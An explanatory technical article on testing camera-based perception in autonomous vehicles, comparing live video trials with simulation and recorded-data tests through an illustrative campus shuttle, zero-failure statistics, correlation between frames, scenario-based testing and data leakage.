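# Validating learned perception in autonomous systems: limited live video trials compared with testing in the development environment

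## What live video trials and development tests each observe

Many autonomous vehicles, drones and mobile robots use cameras to find their way. A neural network takes in each image and outputs a list of the objects in it and their positions. The network learns to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post by training on large numbers of labelled images. Because developers don't write the rules it uses, and nobody can read them from the trained network, an assessor judging whether learned perception is safe to release relies heavily on tests. The development process also provides evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) starts from how developers chose the algorithm, gathered the data and trained the network, and treats trials as a way to confirm or revise the confidence that this gives.

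Developers do much of their testing in the *development environment*, the computers, datasets, simulators and tools they use to train and test a model away from its place of use. They can also run a *live video experiment*, in which the system processes its own camera feed in real time in a real setting, usually for only a few hours or days. Either way, the result applies to one *system under test*, a fixed version of the model, software and hardware, so changing the lens or retraining the network makes it a different system.

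### From camera to brakes

The example here is an invented campus shuttle, and all its figures are illustrative. It carries passengers on roads between university buildings at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), by day and at dusk, in dry weather and light rain. Those roads, speeds, weather and light make up its *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work. Its *operational profile* is how often each situation within the ODD occurs in real use. Such situations include students crossing between lectures, a delivery van blocking the view and a jogger at dusk. An *encounter* is one complete meeting with a relevant object, such as a person crossing the road ahead. Testers count failures by encounter rather than by image because the shuttle may still stop in time if its detector misses the object in one image out of forty.

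The shuttle must complete a chain of steps before it brakes for a pedestrian. The camera exposes an image, reads it out and sends it to a computer, which decodes it and holds it until the detection network is free. The network outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. Further software drops the boxes that score below a threshold, links the rest from image to image and estimates their distance. A planner then decides whether to slow down and sends its command to the brake controller. If the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 5.1 m to stop, and every 100 ms of delay along the chain adds 0.56 m.

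The neural network may account for little of that delay. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer timed each stage on a miniature car that sends its images by Wi-Fi to a nearby computer (*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, 2026). The median delay from image capture to motor command was 59.5 ms, of which the neural network took 2.5 ms. The worst case was 308 ms, long enough for the shuttle to travel 1.7 m. A wired camera would change the proportions, but full-size vehicles have other overheads. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that, on a full-size vehicle running the Autoware driving software, communication in the perception stage took about as long as the detection and tracking algorithms.

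Added delay can turn a passing test result into a failing one. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), driving models completed at least 91% of routes with up to 100 ms of added delay. At 200 ms they completed under 9%, and collision rates reached 83–100%. Couto and colleagues saw no such sharp drop when they added up to 300 ms in a simulated copy of their car, but the real car drives at 0.15 m/s and covers only 4.5 cm in that time. How much delay a system can tolerate depends on its speed and task.

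### Four separate choices

A test designer can make four choices separately: real or synthetic images, live or recorded input, an open or a closed loop, and controlled or naturally occurring situations. People often mix these choices together when they describe the contrast between live video trials and development tests as "real against simulated".

Recorded road video replayed on a workstation has real pixels and naturally occurring situations, but it lacks live timing and feedback. The workstation can pause on each image for as long as the network needs, whereas on the road objects keep moving while the network computes. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, measured the effect of this delay. They compared a detector's latest available output at every moment with where the objects were by then, instead of with the image that produced it. Average precision, a standard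 detection score with a maximum of 100, fell from 38.0 to 6.2. Tracking, forecasting and better scheduling brought it back to 17.8. Simulated unlimited computing power raised it only to 20.3, so the hardware of 2020 explains only part of the loss.

In a *closed-loop test*, the system's output affects its later inputs. If the shuttle brakes, the next image shows the pedestrian from farther back than it would have otherwise. A recording cannot supply that image, so *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, offers closed-loop evaluation only in its simulated part. In an *open-loop test*, the output does not affect later inputs. Such tests are cheap and reproducible, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes, but they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake.

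Open-loop tests predict some aspects of closed-loop driving better than others. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) ran three steering networks through more than 700 scenarios. Every large open-loop error led to a severe safety violation in closed loop, but many closed-loop violations came from small errors that built up over time, without any large open-loop error. They also could not find conditions under which the two kinds of test would agree with a probability above 71%. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.90 between an open-loop planning score and a closed-loop driving score. These findings are compatible because an open-loop score can be a fair guide to which system drives better overall without reliably showing whether a given system will fail at a given crossing,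 which a safety assessor needs to know.

Closed-loop testing also makes it hard to tell how far the detector contributed to a late stop, because the shuttle's own braking alters the images. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) addresses this by replaying a fixed vehicle path in the simulator, so that weather and lighting can vary without affecting the path. This test is synthetic but open-loop, whereas many people expect simulator tests to be closed-loop.

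The fourth choice is whether staff control what happens in front of the camera. On a closed road, they can pull a dummy across the shuttle's path at a known time and place. On an open campus, events are unplanned, so staff need *ground truth*, an independent record of what was there. They can't rely on the detector's log for this because it omits any pedestrian the detector missed.

In shadow mode, a system runs on live, real-world input without controlling the vehicle, so the test is open-loop. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with such a mode, in which the sensors and computers run while the actuator interfaces stay electronically disconnected. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) applies the idea to a single part of the software, which processed live sensor data for diagnosis while a separate network controlled the vehicle.

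### The four TIGARS levels

TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on the assurance of autonomous road vehicles, arranged tests in levels by how much of the machine and its surroundings is real. The table summarizes the strengths and weaknesses of each level, as listed in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020).

| Level | Set-up | Strengths | Weaknesses |
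|---|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual | The model runs on a computer with electronic inputs | Control over many conditions; accident sequences without risk; potentially cheap, quick and repeatable; possible early in development; full monitoring, so faults are easier to locate | Unrealistic inputs; sensor model may not match a real sensor's resolution or timing; heavy computing; no effects of bumps, wet or temperature; hard to involve users |
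| Hardware in the loop | The model runs on representative hardware with virtual or artificial inputs, such as a vehicle in a room of monitors | Control over many conditions; accident sequences at little or no risk; trust in the hardware; potentially repeatable; faults easier to locate; users can take part | Some inputs still unrealistic; computing demand may be large; no actual movement, or altered response times; users may behave differently or feel simulation sickness |
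| Controlled real-world trial | The full system runs on a test track | Real inputs, including unanticipated events; low risk to third parties; users can take part | Less control; much harder to repeat; harder to find how and where a fault arose |
| Uncontrolled real-world trial | The full system runs in a public place | Real inputs, including unanticipated events; users can take part | No control; more risk to third parties, depending on precautions; hard to repeat; hard to find how and where a fault arose |

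Live video experiments are in the last two rows. The word "potentially" in the first two rows matters because the project's own golf-cart simulator did not repeat its timing from run to run. The levels also do not correspond to the four choices. A network that classifies stored photographs on an office computer and a closed-loop driving simulator both count as fully virtual, but "unrealistic inputs" is a fair complaint only against the simulator. Shadow mode fits the last row badly, because a system that cannot steer or brake adds little risk for bystanders. A test report therefore needs more detail than a level's name. Ryan, Fetcher and Imai's *Using simulation*, guidance that grew out of the same project, asks developers to specify and justify the role of each kind of simulation they use.

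### Six components, each real or simulated

A finer description comes from Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, who reviewed 235 studies and split each experiment into six components:

- *scenario*: the road and the environmental conditions;
- *actors*: other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and their behaviour;
- *perception*: the sensing, and the observations that reach the driving system;
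- *localization*: the estimate of the vehicle's own position and state;
- *actuation*: steering, brakes, throttle and vehicle dynamics;
- *control*: the driving software and the computer that executes it.

Each element of a test may be real or simulated within one experiment. For example, a shuttle may drive around an empty car park while software draws a virtual pedestrian into its camera images. The scenario, localization, control and actuation are then real, the pedestrian is simulated, and perception is a mixture. This test can show whether the brakes respond in time, but it gives weak evidence about how the camera renders a real person against low sun.

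*DriveE2E* (2025) also combines real and simulated data. Other road users follow paths recorded from real traffic, while the simulator generates the camera views. The vehicle under test can act freely, but the other road users don't react to it, so a simulated pedestrian would keep walking even if the shuttle failed to yield.

Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that "real" perception content includes recorded images, so a study can use it without moving a vehicle. They therefore note the source of each experiment separately, for instance a physical vehicle, live hardware, a recorded dataset or a simulator.

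### What each test can observe

The next table compares three common set-ups for the shuttle.

| | Recorded road video on a workstation | Closed-loop simulator | Live video experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Only those that a camera has already captured | On demand, in the form that someone has modelled | Seldom within hours or days; staff can stage some on a closed site |
| Sensor defects | Those of the recording camera on that day | Those in the sensor model | Those of the system's own camera, such as dirt, glare and vibration |
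| Latency | Computing time on the workstation | Delays that someone has put into the model | The whole chain, given a time stamp at each stage; in shadow mode, only as far as the unused command |
| Unexpected objects | Those in the recording | New combinations of modelled objects, but no unmodelled ones | Those that turn up, provided that independent ground truth reveals a miss |
| Repeatability | Identical images every time | High in principle; random seeds and timing can alter a run | Low, because light, traffic and people change |
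| Internal states | All | All, plus the exact position of every object | Those that the on-board logger can store |
| Effects of the system's own actions | None | Yes, within the limits of the models | Yes if it controls the vehicle; none in shadow mode |

Live trials and development tests differ most in latency. For a robot controller, *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) reports a feedback delay of 2.04 ms in simulation and 71.01 ms on hardware. Camera capture and exposure, which the simulation did not include, account for 62 ms of the hardware delay. The model's computing time was 1.95 ms in both, so timing only the model would not have revealed the difference.

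A short live run can expose a fault of this type. Couto and colleagues recorded 727 seconds of autonomous driving. They configured the image pipeline for ten images a second but obtained 7.5–7.9, with gaps of up to 1.04 seconds. At 20 km/h the shuttle would cover 5.8 m in the longest gap, more than its whole braking distance. Persistent faults show up within minutes of live driving, but a child running out from behind a van may not appear in weeks. The simulator can repeat that scenario a thousand times in an afternoon, though results can vary between runs. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports a variation of about five points of driving score in one simulator for the same model with different random seeds.

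### Two ways a simulated verdict can be wrong

The *reality gap* is the difference between a simulated result and the corresponding real one. *Fidelity* is how accurately a simulation reproduces a stated property of the real thing, so a simulator may have high fidelity for braking and low fidelity for glare. Simulated road markings can look wrong to a person without changing the shuttle's behaviour. A difference matters for a test only if it changes the verdict, and Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways it can.

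*False confidence* is the error of passing a system in simulation when it would fail in reality. Suppose that the simulator delivers images without camera delay, and that the shuttle stops with 1 m to spare in all of 1,000 simulated crossings at dusk. On the real shuttle, low-light exposure, image transport and the brake controller add 300 ms of delay. The shuttle therefore travels 1.7 m farther and stops 0.7 m past where the pedestrian is standing.

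A *false alarm in simulation* is a simulated failure that does not occur in reality. For example, the renderer draws a dark coat in nearly the same flat grey as the road, and the detector misses the person wearing it in 900 of 1,000 runs. Staff then pull a dummy in a dark coat across a closed road 50 times at dusk. The detector finds it every time, because real cloth has folds and edges that the renderer left out. By then the team may have spent weeks collecting training images to fix a defect that the shuttle does not have.

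False confidence from simulation can lead to someone being injured, while a false failure wastes time and money. False confidence is also harder to discover. Engineers can check a simulated failure by staging that particular crossing on a real road, but a false pass is listed among all the other passes, with nothing to show which one to check.

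## From a safety goal to the number of tests needed

The hazard is that the shuttle hits a pedestrian whom it detected too late. To count failures, the team first has to define a failure that staff can check for in every encounter. It then has to work out how many encounters it needs to support the claim it wants to make.

### From a hazard to a pass criterion

Whether a detection comes too late depends on how far the shuttle travels before it stops. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calculate this distance for a car that must halt at a stop sign:

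stopping distance in metres = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. The first term is the distance the vehicle covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance covered while braking. On dry asphalt f is between 0.70 and 0.80, and on a wet or icy surface it can be from 0.1 to 0.6. At 30 mph, with a reaction time of one second, a vehicle needs 25.8 m to stop on a dry road (f = 0.75) and 50.7 m on a wet one (f = 0.25).

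The table applies the formula to the invented shuttle at 20 km/h, so its distances are illustrative.

| Reaction time | Dry asphalt (f = 0.75) | Wet asphalt (f = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.9 m | 9.2 m |
| 1 s | 7.7 m | 12.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 10.5 m | 14.7 m |
| 2 s | 13.2 m | 17.5 m |

On a dry road at this speed, reaction time adds more to the stopping distance than braking does. With r = 1, the shuttle covers 5.6 m of its 7.7 m stopping distance before the brakes act. Vassilev and colleagues cite average reaction times of 0.82–0.93 s for automated vehicles in California, with a standard deviation of 0.54 s, so a team that allows only for the average will often underestimate the stopping distance. The team should measure the shuttle's own reaction times and use a value near the slow end of the range.

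The formula also needs checking against the vehicle's actual brakes. Vassilev and colleagues describe the result as a "comfortable stop", but the dry-road figure corresponds to a deceleration of about 7.2 m/s², which would throw standing passengers forward. At the 3 m/s² assumed earlier for the shuttle, the dry distance with r = 1 is 10.7 m. The wet-road figure of 12.0 m requires only 2.4 m/s², so requiring detection by 12 m covers both cases.

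In the NIST study, the car can stop comfortably if the average confidence of several detection models reaches a threshold while the sign is still at least one stopping distance away. Vassilev and colleagues chose this threshold for that one manoeuvre and do not offer it as a general safety benchmark. The shuttle has a single detector followed by tracking software, so its team might, for example, set two requirements for a pedestrian on or entering the shuttle's path. The tracker must be following the pedestrian by the time the shuttle is 12 m away, and it must not lose them for more than three images in a row until the shuttle has stopped or the path is clear. An encounter that fails either requirement is a miss. The second requirement ensures that detection is stable. Without it, a single chance detection at 15 m would count as a pass even if the detector then lost the pedestrian for a second.

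The count can change depending on when the team measures the 12 m and which encounters it excludes. If the team measures the distance when the output reaches the planner, the measurement already includes the effect of camera and network delays, and r has to cover only planning and braking. If it uses the time stamp of the image, r must cover those delays as well. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 6 m ahead, no detector could have reported that person at 12 m. The team should exclude this encounter from the count because it tests whether the planner slows down beside parked vans. It should write down such exclusions before the trial, because afterwards it may be tempted to find reasons to discount misses.

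### What a run without misses shows

Suppose that every encounter has the same probability p of a miss, and that one encounter's result has no influence on another's. The probability of n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

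Taking natural logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for samples above 30.

In an illustrative trial, the shuttle drives for 20 hours and meets 30 pedestrians an hour, which makes 600 encounters. If it misses none, the exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.498%, and the rule of three gives 0.5%. The team can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of at most about 1 in 200. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a higher miss rate would complete 600 encounters without a miss less than 5% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower.

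A single miss raises the bound. The team now looks for the value of p at which one miss or none would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ + 600·p·(1 − p)⁵⁹⁹ = 0.05

The solution is about 0.8%, and two misses would raise it to about 1%. The team cannot repair the fault, drive another hour without a miss and return to 0.5%, because the repaired shuttle is a different system under test.

A failure rate is incomplete without its confidence level. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on how far automated vehicles must drive to demonstrate their reliability, note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, the shuttle's clean run would support a claimed failure rate of at most 0.12%, while at 99% it would support only the weaker claim of 0.76%. The rule of three applies only at 95% confidence, but *Statistical design considerations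 for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a simple expression for other levels.

Whether 0.5% is good enough depends on how much the shuttle is used. If it runs for 2,500 hours a year and has 75,000 encounters (again illustrative), a 0.5% miss rate would mean 375 missed pedestrians a year. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean seven or eight. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the team needs 29,956 encounters without a miss, or about 1,000 hours of driving at the same pace. If there is one miss, the team needs about 47,400 encounters in total.

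A system that only just meets its target, with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of completing the test's 29,956 encounters without a miss. At 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, the chance is still only 74%. A short trial, however, can pass a system that falls well short of the target. A shuttle that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would complete the 600-encounter trial without a miss 55% of the time, so passing the trial cannot distinguish it from a much better shuttle.

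*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also warns reviewers not to conclude from zero events that a treatment is harmless, and tells them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. The same question applies to the shuttle's ground truth. If the independent record captures only half of all misses, the bound doubles to about 1%. The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the trial. If 15 of the 600 encounters were at dusk in light rain, finding no misses in those 15 shows only that the miss rate in such conditions is below 18%.

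### Why millions of frames are not millions of tests

At 30 images a second, the 20-hour trial produces 2.16 million frames. Using the rule of three on that total, the team would claim fewer than 1.4 misses per million frames. But most of those frames contain no pedestrian for the detector to miss. If each encounter lasts two seconds, it contributes 60 frames, and the trial has 36,000 frames with a pedestrian. Using only those frames, the team would still claim a miss rate below about 1 in 12,000, which is far too optimistic.

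The problem is that neighbouring frames are nearly copies of each other. One thirtieth of a second after a missed frame, the pedestrian is wearing the same coat against the same hedge in the same light, and the detector will probably miss them again. A frame that it gets right says equally little about the next encounter. Survey statisticians handle the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They replace the number of observations n by an effective number:

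effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per encounter, and the correlation ρ measures how alike the results within an encounter are. If ρ is 0, the frames are independent and all 36,000 count. If ρ is 1, every frame in an encounter has the same result, so the effective number of frames is 600, one per encounter. With an illustrative ρ of 0.9, the denominator is 1 + 59 × 0.9 = 54.1, so the 36,000 frames are equivalent to about 665 independent ones, and doubling the frame rate would hardly change that number.

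The team would need to know ρ to gain the extra 65 observations by counting frames and correcting for correlation. A trial without misses contains no information about how misses cluster, so the team would have to estimate ρ from earlier recordings. It would not need ρ if it counted encounters instead.

Encounters can be correlated as well. Suppose that the shuttle collects its 600 encounters in 20 one-hour sessions, four a day for five days, with each session at one crossing. The 30 encounters in a session share the same background, sun angle and dirt on the lens, and the same students may cross twice. If their correlation is 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. The 600 encounters then count as 245 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.5% to 1.2%. With a correlation of 0.2, they count as 88, and the bound is 3.3%. These figures are illustrative, and they still treat the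 sessions as independent, although sessions on the same day share weather and sessions at the same crossing share lamp posts and hedges.

A team therefore learns more from many short sessions on different days and at different sites than from a few long sessions with the same total hours. A thousand hours at a single crossing in June would satisfy the zero-failure bound, but would provide little evidence of how the system performs in November.

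### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Engineers faced this arithmetic long before they put neural networks into vehicles. In civil aviation, the target is often fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this target leaves a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer such a failure within 30 years.

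In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order. They assumed a constant failure rate and a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The first failure would take, on average, over a million years with one unit on test, 11,415 years with 100 units, and 114 years with 10,000 units. Stopping at the first failure makes the test as short as possible, but a conclusion based on one failure would have a large chance of being wrong.

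Butler and Finelli also examine two ways of saving time. The first is a *reliability growth model*. Software improves as engineers remove faults, so the model fits a curve to the failures so far and extends it to predict the reliability after further repairs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Continuing the same curve to the aviation target would take 23 repairs, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those faults. The second way is to run tests faster than real time, which helps if the system receives few inputs. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each in a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years. With ten inputs a second, it again takes over a million years, and a camera delivers thirty frames a second. Butler and Finelli add that checking whether an answer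 was right often takes longer than producing it. Labelling video by hand is an example.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. They show that an assessor who starts from a form of complete ignorance, and then sees a system run for a time t without failing, should give it a 50% chance of running for another t without failing. After 20 failure-free hours, the shuttle would therefore have a 50% chance of completing the next 20 without failure. For the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would need a billion failure-free hours of testing. A stronger prior belief shortens the test, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours,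 but can test for only a thousand, would essentially have to believe before the test that the system could run for a million.

They also explain why finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In tests of a command and control system, each unit of mean time to failure required 22 units of test time after the 40th failure and 70 after the 130th.

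Kalra and Paddock applied the classical version of the argument to cars. Their benchmark is the US fatality rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated the driving needed for three claims, each with 95% confidence. The times in the table are for 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph, a larger fleet than any they knew of in 2016.

| Claim | Benchmark: fatalities (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Benchmark: reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
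|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is no higher than the benchmark, after driving without any failure | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The measured failure rate is accurate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The failure rate is 20% better than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

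The 275 million miles come from the same zero-failure formula as the shuttle's 600 encounters, with miles in place of encounters. The other claims need more driving because the team must observe enough fatal crashes to measure a rate, about 96 for an accuracy of 20%. A bigger fleet can finish the driving in fewer years, but it must still cover the same total number of miles.

These figures depend on assumptions that favour the tester. Kalra and Paddock treat the human fatality rate as known exactly, although it changes from year to year, and they say that allowing for this would increase the mileage. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same, whereas developers update their software often. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes a reply in which Strigini states this assumption and defends the conclusion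 as right for anyone whose only evidence of safety is how far the vehicle has driven without an accident.

That condition allows for other evidence, such as the design process, simulation and component tests, and for measuring something more frequent than deaths. The shuttle's target of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters is practical to test because missed pedestrians are far more common than injured ones. Suppose that 1 miss in 100 leads to a collision, because most people step back or the safety driver brakes. At 75,000 encounters a year, the shuttle would then hit someone about once in 13 years. These figures are illustrative, and the 1 in 100 needs separate evidence because counting misses doesn't show how many lead to collisions.

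### Finding faults and estimating risk

Developers usually prefer testing selected difficult scenarios, such as a child behind a van or a cyclist against low sun, to driving for a thousand uneventful hours. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) compares this practice with driving for distance and connects both to an older distinction in software engineering. *Debug testing* looks for faults so that engineers can repair them. *Acceptance testing* estimates how often the finished system will fail in use, so testers normally draw cases at random from the operational profile. Ordinary driving does this automatically, because each situation comes up about as often as it will in use.

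For risk estimation they define the *probability of failure per scenario*. It is the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. The assessor decides what counts as a failure, for example a crash, a near miss or, for the shuttle, a missed pedestrian. If a team divides the ODD into scenario types, it can multiply the failure probability within each type by that type's share of real use and add the results. The shuttle might have these illustrative values:

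| Scenario type | Share of encounters | Probability of a miss | Contribution per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing in daylight | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 |
| Crossing at dusk | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Pedestrian partly hidden by a van | 1% | 1 in 50 | 2.0 |

The total is 3.8 misses per 10,000 encounters, and more than half of them come from 1% of the encounters. A team that ran equal numbers of tests in the three types would see a miss rate of about 0.7%, over 18 times the real figure. Weighting each type would correct this, but only if the weights were right. If vans hide 2% of pedestrians instead of 1%, the total rises to 5.8 per 10,000. A scenario suite without an operational profile therefore can't give a risk estimate, however many scenarios it contains. Zhao and colleagues likewise point out that even when a team has covered 100% of the scenario space, the remaining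 risk is unknown.

Scenario tests might still be the better way to find faults. Zhao and colleagues test this idea with a simple model in which the system has one fault, and any test that triggers it leads to a perfect repair. If the fault causes a failure with probability q in a random scenario, it remains after t random tests with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. The average failure probability after testing is then q(1 − q)ᵗ. In scenario testing, the probability that the fault remains depends on how many tests the team runs on the scenario type that contains it.

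Suppose the shuttle's team can run 600 tests. It can draw them at random from normal use or run 30 in each of 20 scenario types. The table shows two illustrative faults that are equally dangerous overall.

| | Fault in a rare scenario type | Fault in a common scenario type |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters belonging to that type | 1% | 50% |
| Probability of a miss within that type | 10% | 0.2% |
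| Misses per 1,000 encounters before testing | 1 | 1 |
| Average after 600 random tests | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average after 30 tests in each of 20 types | 0.04 | 0.94 |

If the fault is in the rare type, random driving produces about six relevant encounters, while the scenario plan produces 30 and will probably expose the fault. If it is in the common type, random driving produces about 300, while the scenario plan still produces only 30 because its other 570 tests cover types without the fault. If the team divides its tests equally among the types, the scenario plan does better when the faulty type is rarer in real use than in the test plan. If a fault affects all types alike, the scenario plan does better only if its tests trigger the fault more often than random ones do. Neither method is always better, and a team can't know in advance which case it faces.

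The number of faults repaired is also a poor guide to safety. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Zhao and colleagues put the share of such faults at over 60% for large IBM systems. A team could therefore repair many faults without making anyone noticeably safer. Ordinary driving, by contrast, tends to expose the faults that people will encounter.

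The assumption that a repair is perfect is more doubtful for a neural network than for ordinary code. A programmer can often correct one line without changing the rest, but retraining the shuttle's detector on images of people behind vans changes weights throughout the network, and the detector may start to miss people it used to find. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure caused by the repair. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independent tests with a constant failure rate is also only an approximation. They mention conservative Bayesian inference, which works with partial prior knowledge, as one way to estimate risk when test data are scarce.

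If staff pull a dummy across the road in front of the shuttle at dusk 50 times, they may find a fault, but those crossings cannot be added to the 600 natural encounters in the zero-failure bound because staff chose the situation. Natural encounters can count if the trial's routes and hours match those of the planned service and the system does not change during the trial. The team should therefore look for faults first, using the scenarios that seem most likely to expose them, and start counting encounters only after the last repair.

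## Testing on recorded images and video

Testing on recorded video is the cheapest way to look for faults, but a good score means little if the network trained on similar images or if dangerous misses count no more than harmless ones.

### Keeping the test recordings separate

The team first freezes the system under test by storing the network's weights, the image-processing code, the tracker and every threshold under one version number, because raising the detector's confidence threshold can cause new misses just as retraining can. The team then needs recordings that were not used to train the network.

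Shuffling video images and setting aside 20% of them for testing leaves most test images with an almost identical neighbour in the training set, a problem engineers call *data leakage*. Each image has one neighbour before it and one after it, and the chance that both are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test images have at least one neighbour in the training set. A network that has memorized that neighbour will score well even if it cannot detect anyone new.

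*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, includes a way to measure it. A program computes a 64-bit fingerprint for each image, which changes little when the image changes little, and groups images whose fingerprints differ from a central one in at most six bits. The leakage rate is then

leakage rate = test images with a group member in the training set / all test images

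Splitting the images at random gave a rate of 0.75. Assigning whole groups to one side or the other brought it to zero.

Leakage can greatly inflate a score. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) used 6,285 road images from seven drives, recorded in different places. They trained a detector on five drives and tested it on the other two. Then they replaced training images with copies of a growing share of the test images, and retrained the detector ten times at each step. On the same test images, its mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.486 without leakage, 0.595 with 10% of the test images leaked and 0.835 with all of them leaked. These were exact copies, so near-copies may inflate a score less, but *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) finds that models memorize near-identical images too.

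Fingerprints catch neighbouring frames, but they may not match two pictures of the same crossing taken an hour apart, and a network can still learn that people tend to appear beside that hedge. The shuttle's team should therefore keep whole drives out of training, including every drive from certain dates and certain sites. Drives on new dates at familiar crossings resemble the shuttle's daily service, while drives at new sites show how much the detector relies on familiar backgrounds, which will matter if the university adds a stop. The team also needs separate recordings for choosing thresholds, because the test recordings are no longer an independent test if the team uses them to tune the system.

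### What an average score can hide

Next, staff draw a box around every pedestrian in the test recordings and note the distance, the light, the weather and how much of the person is visible. They should work from images without the detector's boxes, because someone who is correcting those boxes will easily overlook a pedestrian the detector missed.

A program then compares the detector's boxes with the labelled ones. It usually counts a detection as correct if the area shared by the two boxes is a large enough fraction of the total area they cover. *Precision* is the share of detections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. *Average precision* summarizes this trade-off by averaging precision over the range of recall, and *mean average precision* averages the result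 over object types.

None of these scores accounts for where the object was. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 m ahead on a collision course.

Suppose the shuttle's team retrains its detector on many new daylight images, then runs the old and new versions on the same 2,000 recorded encounters. The shuttle doesn't run at night, so dusk is its darkest condition. The figures are illustrative.

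| Light and closest distance | Encounters | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, beyond 12 m | 1,000 | 200 | 120 |
| Daylight, within 12 m | 600 | 6 | 5 |
| Dusk, beyond 12 m | 200 | 80 | 60 |
| Dusk, within 12 m | 200 | 4 | 16 |
| All | 2,000 | 290 | 201 |

Overall recall rises from 85.5% to almost 90%, but almost entirely because the new version detects more people who are too far away to matter. A team that looked only at overall recall would release this version, even though at dusk it misses four times as many of the pedestrians whom the shuttle could hit.

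With only 200 encounters in the dangerous group, the team should check that the increase isn't due to chance. Both versions were tested on the same encounters, so only those where their results differ help to compare them. The evidence for a difference is weakest if no encounter was missed by both versions. In that case the results differ on 20 encounters, 4 missed only by the old version and 16 only by the new one. If the versions were equally good and the encounters independent, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time.

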